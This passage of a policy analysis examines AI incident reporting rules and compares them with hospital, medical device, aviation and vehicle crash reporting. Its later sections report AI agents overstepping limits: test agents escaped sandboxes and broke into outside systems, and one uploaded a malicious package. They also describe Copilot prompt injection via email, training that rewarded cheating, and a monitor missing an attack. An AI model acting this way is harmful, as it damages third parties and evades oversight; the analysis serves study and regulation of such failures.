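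| A frontier model deceives its developer in ordinary use, and staff stop it before any harm | Not on the Act's list of harms | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, if it took significant uninstructed actions |
| A patient dies after a falsely low score from the hospital model | Yes, though device law may govern the report | No; the model is below the computing threshold | No; the model is not an agent |

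The federal practices could become binding on some companies through state law. California and New York can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards the state judges to be substantially equivalent to its own or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, and it violates state law if it does not.

Companies also share information outside these duties. Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes formal incident reporting from voluntary sharing, such as briefing an agency on early test results. Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It found that the details of how companies use the agreement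 are unclear. Voluntary sharing can include events that no legal definition covers, but if a company shares nothing, a regulator cannot tell whether it has had no problems or has chosen not to mention them.

### Should companies report near misses?

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara notes in a brief that the public learned of the recent break-ins only through independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that were breached and the developers' own disclosures. If regulators still depend on such sources where reporting laws already exist, the laws are probably missing important events. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' threshold for reporting.

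Widening the law to internal models would change less in California, where SB 53 already covers them, than in the EU, where Article 73 applies only to systems on the market. SB 53 reports must state whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The break-ins went unreported in California because they caused too little harm, so the state would have to lower its harm threshold to require reports of similar incidents.

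The first argument for a narrow trigger is legal certainty. A death or an injury is usually easy to establish, while a near miss depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the hospital model gives a falsely low score and a nurse was about to check the patient anyway, one inspector might see a near miss and another a routine error. A company that faces a $1 million fine needs to know whether the event counts as a near miss.

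This objection has some force, but harm-based definitions are also uncertain. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the EU's definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined. Deciding whether an AI system "indirectly" led to a death is often as hard as deciding whether it nearly caused one. The narrow trigger's main advantage is that these arguments arise less often.

The other concern about reporting near misses is the workload, but much of that problem comes from assuming that every event needs the same form and deadline. Suppose that among the 600 deteriorating patients the hospital model misses each year, 30 suffer serious harm and nurses rescue 300 just in time. Reporting near misses would raise the number of reports from 30 to 330. At eight hours per report, the provider's work would rise from 240 hours a year to 2,640, and the authority would have to find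 the 30 serious cases among the rest. Near misses do not need full reports, however. If each took ten minutes on a short form, the 300 near misses would add 50 hours a year.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that, before releasing a system to the public, developers write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the system is safe enough. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours. The regime would therefore not need to define near misses. For example, if a developer had claimed that its test agents could not reach outside systems, it would have to report the first time one did, even if no damage resulted.

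Under the proposal, whether a failure must be reported depends on how precisely the developer words its claims. A developer that wanted to avoid reports would write "we maintain appropriate containment," which is harder to refute than "test agents cannot connect to the internet." A regulator would therefore have to approve the claims in advance. Companies would also need a case for models they never intend to release, or the rules would still not cover the internal tests that caused trouble in 2026.

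Legislators could make a narrower change and require developers to report whenever an AI agent enters a computer system without the system owner's permission, whether or not it causes harm. This would capture most of those break-ins without requiring anyone to estimate what might have happened. The owner's records and the agent's log would usually show whether the agent had entered without permission. The rule would cover the break-ins at Hugging Face, the Australian portal and the companies that Claude and Gemini entered, and two inspectors would probably agree on each of them. It would not cover a model that hides its intentions or nearly escapes, so the state laws would still need their deception category, preferably with a clearer test than "materially increased" risk.

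## Whether mandatory reporting brings earlier detection

Supporters of incident reporting expect it to bring AI failures to light sooner. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University, lists "surfacing problems quickly" among its benefits. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor had requested, made adverse event reporting one of their eight policy principles. But a legal mandate brings earlier detection only if four premises hold:

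1. Someone notices the failure.
2. They attribute it to the AI system.
3. The duty makes them report it when they otherwise would not have.
4. The recipient sees a pattern in the reports sooner than anyone else would.

### How long it takes to collect five reports

Suppose the hospital provider releases a faulty update, and the model then misses 20 more deteriorating patients a month across the 40 hospitals. The regulator acts once it has five reports of these extra misses. If staff attribute 10% of the extra misses to the model and report half of those, the regulator receives 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 report a month.

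| Situation | Attributed to the model | Share of those reported | Reports a month | Months until the fifth report | Extra patients missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 10% | 50% | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| Duty that everyone obeys | 10% | 100% | 2 | 2.5 | 50 |
| No duty, better attribution | 50% | 50% | 5 | 1 | 20 |

These are averages. Reports arrive irregularly, and at one a month the fifth would take eight months or longer about one time in ten.

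The duty can raise only the share of cases that staff report once they have attributed them to the model. Staff already report half of these, so full compliance can at most double the number of reports. Attribution has much more room to improve, because staff overlook the model's role in 90% of cases. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that staff notice every case.

### Harm that hospitals do not record

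The best evidence on whether people notice failures comes from ordinary medical harm, because investigators can search patients' records for events that hospital staff overlooked. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed the records of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. The reviewers found 299 harm events. They then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting or other surveillance systems had recorded each event, and the hospitals answered for 266 of them.

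HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes the missed events largely to narrow definitions of harm. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of the events were missing from the hospitals' systems, and the investigators could not tell whether hospitals had recorded another 16%. Hospitals had definitely recorded the remaining 94 events, or 35%. In 46% of the missed cases, staff did not consider the event to be harm, and in 18%, recording it was not standard practice. Hospitals were no better at recording severe harm than temporary harm.

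A missed warning from an AI model is probably harder to notice than most of these events. An infected wound is visible, but a patient with a falsely low score looks like any other patient who got worse overnight. Staff would see the failure only if they later checked the score.

Hospitals seem to have become better at recording harm since 2012, when HHS OIG found that they failed to record 86% of harm events. New state mandates probably explain little of the change, because 25 states had reporting systems for hospital harm in 2008 and 26 had mandatory ones in 2018. Federal rules that cut payments to hospitals that fail to report certain infections may have helped.

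Automated monitoring can find failures that people overlook, but it also misses some. Sidhu and colleagues note that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in the AI cloud services that Yan and colleagues (2025) studied. Cloud companies monitor their systems far more closely than most hospitals can, so the share that people report may well be higher elsewhere. The figure leaves out incidents that neither people nor monitors found.

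The people who notice an AI failure often work outside the organisation that has to report it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* recommends separate reporting channels for the different groups that may know about incidents, as in pesticide regulation, where farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories all contribute information. A law that places a duty only on the provider does not help a nurse who suspects the model is at fault but does not know whom to tell.

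### Attributing harm to the AI system

Even when staff notice harm, they may blame the wrong cause. One hospital in the inspector general's sample did not report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it. Reviewers found it had developed more than three days after admission. Determining when an infection began is fairly simple compared with determining whether a risk score delayed a patient's treatment.

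Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's database of problems with medical devices, and also found mistaken attribution. Two reports were classified as deaths, although in both cases the family member who called the manufacturer gave no reason to think that the device, a blood glucose meter, was involved. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that its human analyst, not the software, had made the mistake.

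Some failures do not show up in any single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The device is clearly wrong, but a doctor who sees one healthy patient with a score of 80% has no reason to report a malfunction, because one such patient in five should be healthy. The hospital model also misses 15% of deteriorating patients even when it meets its contract, so a single miss is almost no evidence that an update broke it.

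Doctors may also stop using a poor tool without telling anyone. Babic and colleagues give the example of triage software that doctors find useless and ignore. Nobody would normally consider that a reportable event, so the regulator would never hear about it.

Hospitals could improve attribution fairly cheaply by adding the model's last score and version number to every review of an unexpected death or transfer to intensive care. If this raised attribution from 10% to 50%, the fifth report would arrive after one month instead of five, without any new legal duty to report.

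### How far a duty increases reporting

Mandatory reporting is also far from complete. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) followed the 94 events hospitals had recorded. Federal programmes or state law required hospitals to report 15 of them to an outside body, but they reported only five. Two of the unreported events had contributed to patients' deaths. Some staff wrongly believed the events did not meet the criteria, and others could not determine whether their hospital had reported them.

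With only 15 events, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 62%. Hospitals voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 events, or 9%, so a duty may still have increased reporting. But states tend to require reports of the most serious harm, which hospitals might report more often even without a duty.

The gap was smaller in nursing homes, which failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and hospitalization, according to a report listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page. Such falls are easy to notice and attribute. If a duty led hospital staff to report 57% of the cases they attributed to the model, instead of half, the fifth report would arrive after about 4.4 months, not two and a half.

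The model's starting assumption that staff report half of attributed cases may even be optimistic. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals about medical devices. About 45% had encountered a device-related adverse event, while 17% had ever reported one. The surveys varied widely and the two figures come from partly different groups, so the gap between them is only a rough estimate.

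Reports can also arrive too late to be useful. US law gives device manufacturers 30 days to report to the FDA after they learn of a death, serious injury or malfunction. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a 2025 study of 4,432,548 manufacturer reports the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. The researchers compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report.

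| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The study's headline figure of more than 1.2 million late reports includes reports with missing or invalid dates. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, or 16% of the reports with usable dates. Two thirds of these arrived more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event. Three manufacturers accounted for over half of the late reports, so a regulator could probably fix much of the problem with a few enforcement cases. More worryingly, lateness was most common among high-risk devices, at 22.4%, compared with 6.9% for low-risk ones.

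These figures exclude events that manufacturers never reported. They also rely on discovery dates supplied by the manufacturers, and a company could record a later date to appear punctual.

Hospitals file very few of the reports in the FDA's database, although they too must report certain events. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* gives their share as about 0.5% in the United States, compared with 3.3% to 8.6% in Israel. Some hospitals presumably tell the manufacturer, which then files the report and has a commercial interest in how it describes the cause.

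Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend that mandatory AI reporting begin with narrowly defined, severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reporting. They worry that broad or ambiguous duties would discourage participation or swamp the system with poor reports. This limit would make the duty easier to obey but slow the detection of patterns. If one missed patient in 20 dies or suffers serious harm, the faulty update causes one such case a month. Even if hospitals traced every case to the model and reported it, five reports would take five months. If they traced only 10% to the model, five reports would take more than four years.

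### Crash reports that skip the question of cause

A legal duty can avoid the attribution problem if its trigger does not depend on what caused the harm. In June 2021, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, issued a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving vehicles that drive themselves or vehicles with advanced driver assistance, which a person must supervise. The trigger is that the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so the company does not have to decide whether its software was to blame.

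Companies can report only the crashes they learn about. Some makers receive crash data automatically from their cars, while others may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. A company with better crash data may therefore file more reports than a competitor with equally dangerous cars, and NHTSA has warned against comparing companies by their raw totals.

The order has helped the agency find patterns. In May 2024, it opened an investigation of Waymo's driverless taxis after 22 reports of collisions and possible traffic violations, some filed by companies under the order. Several involved gates and chains. A year later, Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles because of a fault in detecting such barriers, though it had already fixed the fault with new software. Waymo had its own crash data, so it might have found the fault without the investigation.

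A prompt incident report can still omit the most important fault, as the Cruise case shows. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. An inspector who checked only the dates would have found that Cruise had reported the crash promptly, but not that the car had moved with a person trapped underneath it.

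Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate criminal case in November 2024, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. The car's video showed what had happened, so the regulator would have depended less on Cruise's description if the order had required companies to attach the recording.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days, instead of one, to report serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the only qualifying event was that a vehicle needed towing. For driverless vehicles, they have to report minor crashes only if they cause at least $1,000 in property damage. The four extra days make little difference to detecting a pattern that takes months to emerge, but losing reports of minor crashes could matter more. Minor crashes are more frequent than fatal ones, so a fault can produce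 a detectable rise in them before it kills anyone.

### Seeing a pattern in the reports

The calculation with five reports leaves out the patients the hospital model misses when it is working normally, which is 600 a year, or 50 a month. If staff attribute 10% of these misses to the model and report half of those, the regulator receives 2.5 reports a month before the faulty update and 3.5 after it. A regulator that opened an investigation after every five reports would open one every two months even without a fault.

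The regulator could instead wait until the number of extra reports is twice the usual chance variation. If it normally expects b reports a month and the fault adds s a month, then after T months it has sT extra reports, while chance variation is about √(bT). Setting sT equal to 2√(bT) gives T = 4b/s². This assumes the regulator knows the normal rate.

| Situation | Normal reports a month (b) | Extra reports a month (s) | Months until the rise stands out |
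|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 2.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Duty that everyone obeys | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| No duty, better attribution | 12.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Hospitals report every deterioration without a flag | 50 | 20 | 0.5 |

The duty still halves the time to detection, but the provider might find the fault first. Under its sample monitoring plan, the provider checks every quarter how many unflagged patients deteriorate, with an alarm set at 4 per 1,000. The update would raise this rate from 3.3 to about 4.6, so the first full quarterly check would very probably detect the fault, after a few weeks to collect the records. That is sooner than the duty would reveal it, even with perfect compliance. A mandate would help more if the provider had no such plan, or if it saw the alarm and did not disclose it.

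The last row of the table applies the idea behind the crash order to hospitals. If hospitals had to report every unflagged deterioration, whatever the cause, the rise would stand out within about two weeks. The regulator would receive 70 reports a month, most of them uninformative on their own. This would be closer to sharing monitoring data than to reporting incidents, and hospitals could send the data as a monthly count.

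Drug regulators often do not know how many people take a drug, so they look for patterns by comparing proportions. They ask whether a particular problem makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about others. Applied to the hospital model, the comparison might look like this:

| | Reports of missed deterioration | Reports of other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
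| Hospital model | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Other models that predict deterioration | 60 | 540 | 600 |

Missed deterioration accounts for 12 of the 40 reports about the hospital model (30%) and 60 of the 600 reports about the others (10%). The proportional reporting ratio is 30% divided by 10%, or 3. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2 counts as a signal if there are at least three reports and the difference is statistically significant. A signal is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the product caused the harm.

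The ratio would be 3 whether the model had scored 20,000 patients or two million, but twelve reported misses would be 6 per 10,000 patients in the first case and 0.06 per 10,000 in the second. If an update doubled every kind of problem, the proportions, and therefore the ratio, would stay the same. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of heart devices, warns that the FDA's database does not record how many procedures doctors perform, so the proportions cannot show which device is riskier.

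Drug regulators can often estimate how much a drug is used from sales or prescriptions, but usually only the provider of an AI system has good figures on its use. California requires four items in a report, and the number of users or decisions is not among them. A provider whose model scores patients, for example, could add the number scored that month to each report with almost no extra work.

Finding a suitable comparison group is also difficult. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes how researchers had to screen reports by hand because the naming system for medical devices has no AI-specific codes. Even once the right reports are found, a few products can dominate them. In Babic and colleagues' data, a machine that identifies microbes and a glucose meter account for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63%. They write that fewer than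 five devices account for more than 98%, but this conflicts with their table, in which the four largest product categories make up only 82%. On either figure, comparing a deterioration model with "all other AI devices" would mostly mean comparing it with a handful of products that have little in common with it.

Many of the reports also lack the details needed to find a cluster. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32% had no event date, compared with 22% for medical devices generally. A regulator with such data could not have seen that the missing blood results came from six hospitals that had changed their laboratory software.

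*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reported adverse events, all involving 36 devices, or 5.2% of its sample. The other devices had no reports. They may be safe, or doctors may not notice when they fail.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this by comparing reports with recalls. They searched for 903 AI devices in the FDA's database and in safety notices from 18 European countries. Of the 77 devices that appeared in at least one source, 21 had been recalled (27%), compared with 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither (2.7%). Reports and notices therefore contain information about which devices have problems.

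But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no entry in either source, so someone must have found about half the problems another way, unless the search by product name missed some entries. Even for the other 21, the study does not show that reports led to the recalls, because Ren and colleagues recorded whether a problem appeared in the databases by August 2024, and some reports may have come after the recall.

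### Treating AI incidents like a disease

Public health agencies never learn of every infection, so they estimate an outbreak from incomplete data. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, apply this approach to AI. They make three corrections to the number of reported incidents: for reports that have not arrived yet, for how much people use the technology, and for media attention. A panel of experts then uses the result to place a type of incident in one of six phases:

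- no evidence that it has occurred
- rare
- expanding rapidly without effective controls
- persistent without effective controls
- persistent but under control
- rare and under control.

Each phase would call for different measures. Regulators might simply watch a rare problem but require reports and audits once it was expanding.

The researchers tested the approach on driverless cars in California, where companies must report collisions to the state within ten days and disclose how far their cars have driven. They compared these mandatory reports with incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12. Shifting them by up to six months produced no significant match, so late press coverage does not explain the difference. When the researchers assigned phases to each series separately, agreement was barely better than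 chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06.

The mandatory reports also showed changes in 2020, 2021 and 2023 that did not appear in the media data. Abraham and colleagues think these probably reflect events such as the pandemic and the suspension of Cruise's operations. This is good evidence that mandatory reports contain much that the press misses, but weaker evidence about early detection, because a change in the number of collisions may only mean that companies drove more or less. Journalists' tendency to ignore minor collisions may also explain part of the difference between the two sources.

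Correcting for usage can change the apparent trend. Over the period with mileage data, the number of media-reported incidents was roughly flat, while the rate per mile appeared to fall. That fall was small enough to be due to chance. For deepfakes, the corrected data suggested a lasting increase from March 2022, about a year before the raw numbers surged. But the researchers found this in hindsight, and they had to estimate usage from the popularity of open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. That popularity may be a poor guide to how many people use deepfakes for fraud.

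Disease agencies also use sentinel surveillance, which would suit AI systems. They recruit a limited number of clinics to look for a disease and report every case, rather than relying on partial reporting from all doctors. Suppose ten of the 40 hospitals reviewed every deteriorating patient whom the model had not flagged. They would normally find 12.5 cases a month, and the faulty update would add five. The rise would stand out after about two months, as quickly as if staff at all 40 hospitals had become five times better at attribution. The ten hospitals would need to review a total of about 18 patients a month, which is manageable. They would have to be varied, because a fault that affected only small hospitals could be missed if all ten were large.

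Medical researchers have made similar proposals. An editorial accompanying the study of late FDA reports argues that active surveillance using data from routine care is essential for device safety, and that the existing database can only supplement it. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in a device's training data, performance and setting of use. These updates could reveal a decline that no individual doctor would notice. Regulators would still need incident reports for rare or unfamiliar failures, because the updates would cover only what someone had decided in advance to measure.

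### Comparing detection before and after a mandate

None of these studies compares how quickly people detected AI failures before and after a reporting duty took effect. Abraham and colleagues compared two sources over the same period. HHS OIG measured hospitals at different times, but the state mandates had hardly changed in between. The device studies examined a system in which manufacturers already had to report. The evidence suggests that reporting duties give regulators information they would otherwise lack, but it does not show whether people detect faulty AI systems earlier as a result, or by how much.

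Researchers could use the staggered start of the EU's rules to test whether mandatory reporting brings earlier detection. Providers of Annex III systems must report serious incidents from December 2027, eight months before providers of AI in regulated products. For both groups, researchers could measure the time from the start of each failure to the first warning outside the provider, before and after December 2027. If that time fell only for Annex III systems, the duty would be a plausible cause. Medical devices would be a poor comparison group because their manufacturers must already report incidents under other laws.

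If detection times have a standard deviation of five months, such a study would need about 63 failures before the mandate and 63 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of two and a half months. Comparing two groups of systems would require more. There may not be enough failures in eight months, so researchers would probably have to include some that fall short of the legal definition of a serious incident.

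Researchers would also need to know when each failure began, which often only the logs can show. The AI Act does not yet require providers to keep logs, and when it does, the minimum retention period will be six months. Much of the evidence from before the mandate may be lost unless researchers arrange with providers and hospitals to preserve logs during 2027.

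## Whether incident reports lead to learning across an industry

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn TWA's.

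Industry-wide learning happens when organisations that did not suffer an incident change something because of it. This takes six steps: someone reports the incident, someone investigates it, the investigation produces a finding, the finding reaches other organisations, they correct their own systems, and someone checks that the corrections worked.

An incident leads to a checked correction only if all six steps succeed. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, only 26% of incidents (0.8^6) lead to one. A mandate that raised reporting from 80% to 100% would increase this share to 33%. If the regulator shares none of its findings, the share is zero, however many reports it receives.

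In the hospital example, the six hospitals with missing blood results would fix their own data. System-wide learning would mean that the other 34 hospitals, and hospitals using a rival provider's model, also check for missing results before those gaps harm a patient.

### Aviation's protected reports

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots had reason to be wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System is voluntary and confidential. Analysts remove names, warn the responsible body about urgent hazards and publish a searchable database. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident.

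NASA's aviation reporting system has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year. Evidently, people will describe their own mistakes if they feel safe doing so. It is much harder to show that the reports prevented accidents. American airlines became far safer over the same decades, but they also adopted collision warnings, more reliable engines and better training. There is no comparable group of airlines that went without the system.

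A 2001 Danish law made it an offence for air traffic controllers not to report incidents, but protected those who reported within 72 hours from sanctions unless they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Journalists could not obtain the reports. Naviair, the air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

The reform almost certainly caused the 65-fold rise in reports, which is too large for chance or extra traffic to explain. But it introduced the duty, the immunity and the secrecy together, so nobody can tell which mattered most. The rise also doesn't show whether the reform prevented any collisions.

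A finding can reach every airline and still not prevent a second accident. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for dealing with the fault to the flight manual. In March 2019, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX followed part of the procedure but could not regain control, and 157 people died. Nobody had adequately checked that an ordinary crew could carry out the procedure in time.

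### Two million reports a year in the English health service

England's National Reporting and Learning System began in 2003 and was collecting about two million reports a year by the end of the 2010s. Spending ten minutes on each report would take about 330,000 hours a year, the work of about 200 full-time staff. National reviewers focused on deaths and severe harm, which made up roughly 1% of reports.

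Carl Macrae, a researcher who had studied airline safety, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health care had copied the wrong part of aviation's approach to incident reporting. Airlines use reports to spot new risks, which they then investigate and fix. The health service focused on collecting reports and treated their number as a measure of safety, although that number depends heavily on how willing staff are to report.

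Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed nearly six million of these reports and found no association between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate. A careful hospital may report more because its staff are alert, and a dangerous one because it has more incidents to report, so the two effects could cancel out. The finding supports Macrae's objection to counting reports, but it doesn't make the reports useless.

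The system did produce national warnings. In 2016, the health service warned hospitals that staff were connecting patients who needed oxygen to ordinary air. Staff kept making the mistake, and a second alert in 2021 told hospitals to remove the air flowmeters from the wards. Removing them works even when a nurse is tired or new, whereas the first alert relied more on staff remembering it.

### What breach notification laws achieved

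The best causal evidence that a disclosure duty reduces harm comes from data security. Starting with California in 2003, US states passed laws at different times requiring companies to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared states before and after they adopted the laws, using identity theft complaints from 2002 to 2009. The laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%.

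The comparison between states rules out many other explanations, such as a national change in crime, though the data depend on victims noticing the theft and complaining. The 6.1% reduction is modest, and it could have happened without companies learning from each other's breaches. People who received a letter could cancel their cards, and companies could improve their security to avoid sending such letters.

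### The disclosures after July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which tested whether one AI developer's report changes what others do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that the company began on 23 July "in response to this incident". Anthropic found suspicious transcripts that day and had identified three break-ins by the next.

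The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so Anthropic missed it for about three months, then found it within two days of looking. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either. Anthropic's own account leaves little doubt that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, although Anthropic might eventually have found the incidents without it.

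The evidence for other disclosures is weaker:

| Disclosure | Incident | What prompted the search |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | Claude models entered three organisations' systems | OpenAI's disclosure, according to Anthropic |
| Meta, 5 August | A model entered another company's system | Unclear |
| Anthropic, September | An earlier Claude model broke into outside systems in January | Gathering transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic |
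| Google, September | Gemini entered three companies' systems | Unclear; Google confirmed it after a newspaper asked |

Meta told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much as other companies' models had, and promised a full retrospective. According to Reuters (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company. Irregular had also run the tests in Anthropic's three incidents, and Anthropic had said on 30 July that Irregular was conducting its own investigation. Meta's case may therefore have been discovered through the supplier the two companies shared.

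The fourth Anthropic incident shows how easily a hurried search can miss relevant records. The AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set that also had internet access. After discovering the gap, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic found no further cases of similar severity.

Some of Anthropic's later changes meet the strict definition of system-wide learning. Anthropic's models had reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake, while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown software flaw to escape. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure made clear that the test environment itself needed hardening. Anthropic moved its high-risk tests to stronger isolation and had its models look for ways out. It also used details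 OpenAI had published to build a simulation for testing models.

All of this followed a public announcement. If OpenAI had told only the EU's AI Office, in confidence, Anthropic would have learned of the breach only if the Office had passed on a warning. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes an earlier incident, in May 2026, when OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages. Some tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. If it had recognised and publicised the problem at the time, other developers might have searched their records two months sooner.

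### What public databases can teach

Before 2026, researchers mostly learned about AI failures from public collections. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, counts more than 10,000 safety incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draw on such coverage and let researchers see which sectors and types of harm recur in the news.

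Entries based on news reports can be unreliable about basic facts. The OECD's monitor has two entries, both with AI-written summaries, on what seems to be the same Meta break-in. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies it as harm to property and disruption of operations, but according to the summary in OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), no damage occurred. Anyone counting entries would count the event twice, with conflicting information about whether it caused harm.

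The databases are weakest on causes. Ezell and colleagues point out that the databases lack the activity logs, system details and information about tools that investigators need. A database might record two crashes by the same model of driverless car as the same kind of failure, even if one car reacted badly to a vehicle braking in front of it and the other misread a stop sign. An engineer at another company would need to know the cause of each crash. There is little evidence that developers have corrected their systems because of an entry in either database.

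### Explaining why an agent failed

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an agent's failure into three types. System factors come from how the developer built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available at the time. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent observed, interpreted, decided or acted, though the term does not imply that it thinks as people do.

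EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers showed that instructions hidden in an email could make the assistant leak confidential data. Public notices explained what had happened, but an outsider could not tell whether the assistant had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway. Better filtering might fix the first problem, while the second would require different training. To find out which had occurred, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning and the change log for Microsoft's fix.

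Anthropic's worst incident shows why all three types matter. In a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The context was misleading because the prompt stated that there was no internet access. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation, by its reasoning.

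By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, after researchers reran the model from particular points in the transcript with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did unless that evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding conversation were much more likely to judge them real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased and its actions reckless. The company also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model had written about its own beliefs.

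A regulator that treated the July report as final would have told other developers to check their network settings, which was good advice but covered only part of the problem. Initial reports should come quickly, and whoever distributes them needs a way to correct them later.

Anthropic had more difficulty finding what in the training caused the behaviour, and it found no single root cause. In a separate experiment, it trained a model on 80 exercises that rewarded cheating or could have rewarded it. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the same model without this extra training did not behave as badly. The experiment shows that such training can cause this behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents.

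Anthropic also checked some of its corrections. In a recreation of the PyPI test, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. But another monitor, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated.

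### Candour and the California lawsuit

Investigations like these require a company to write down what failed, when it found out and which safeguards fell short. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) notes that the same document is just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

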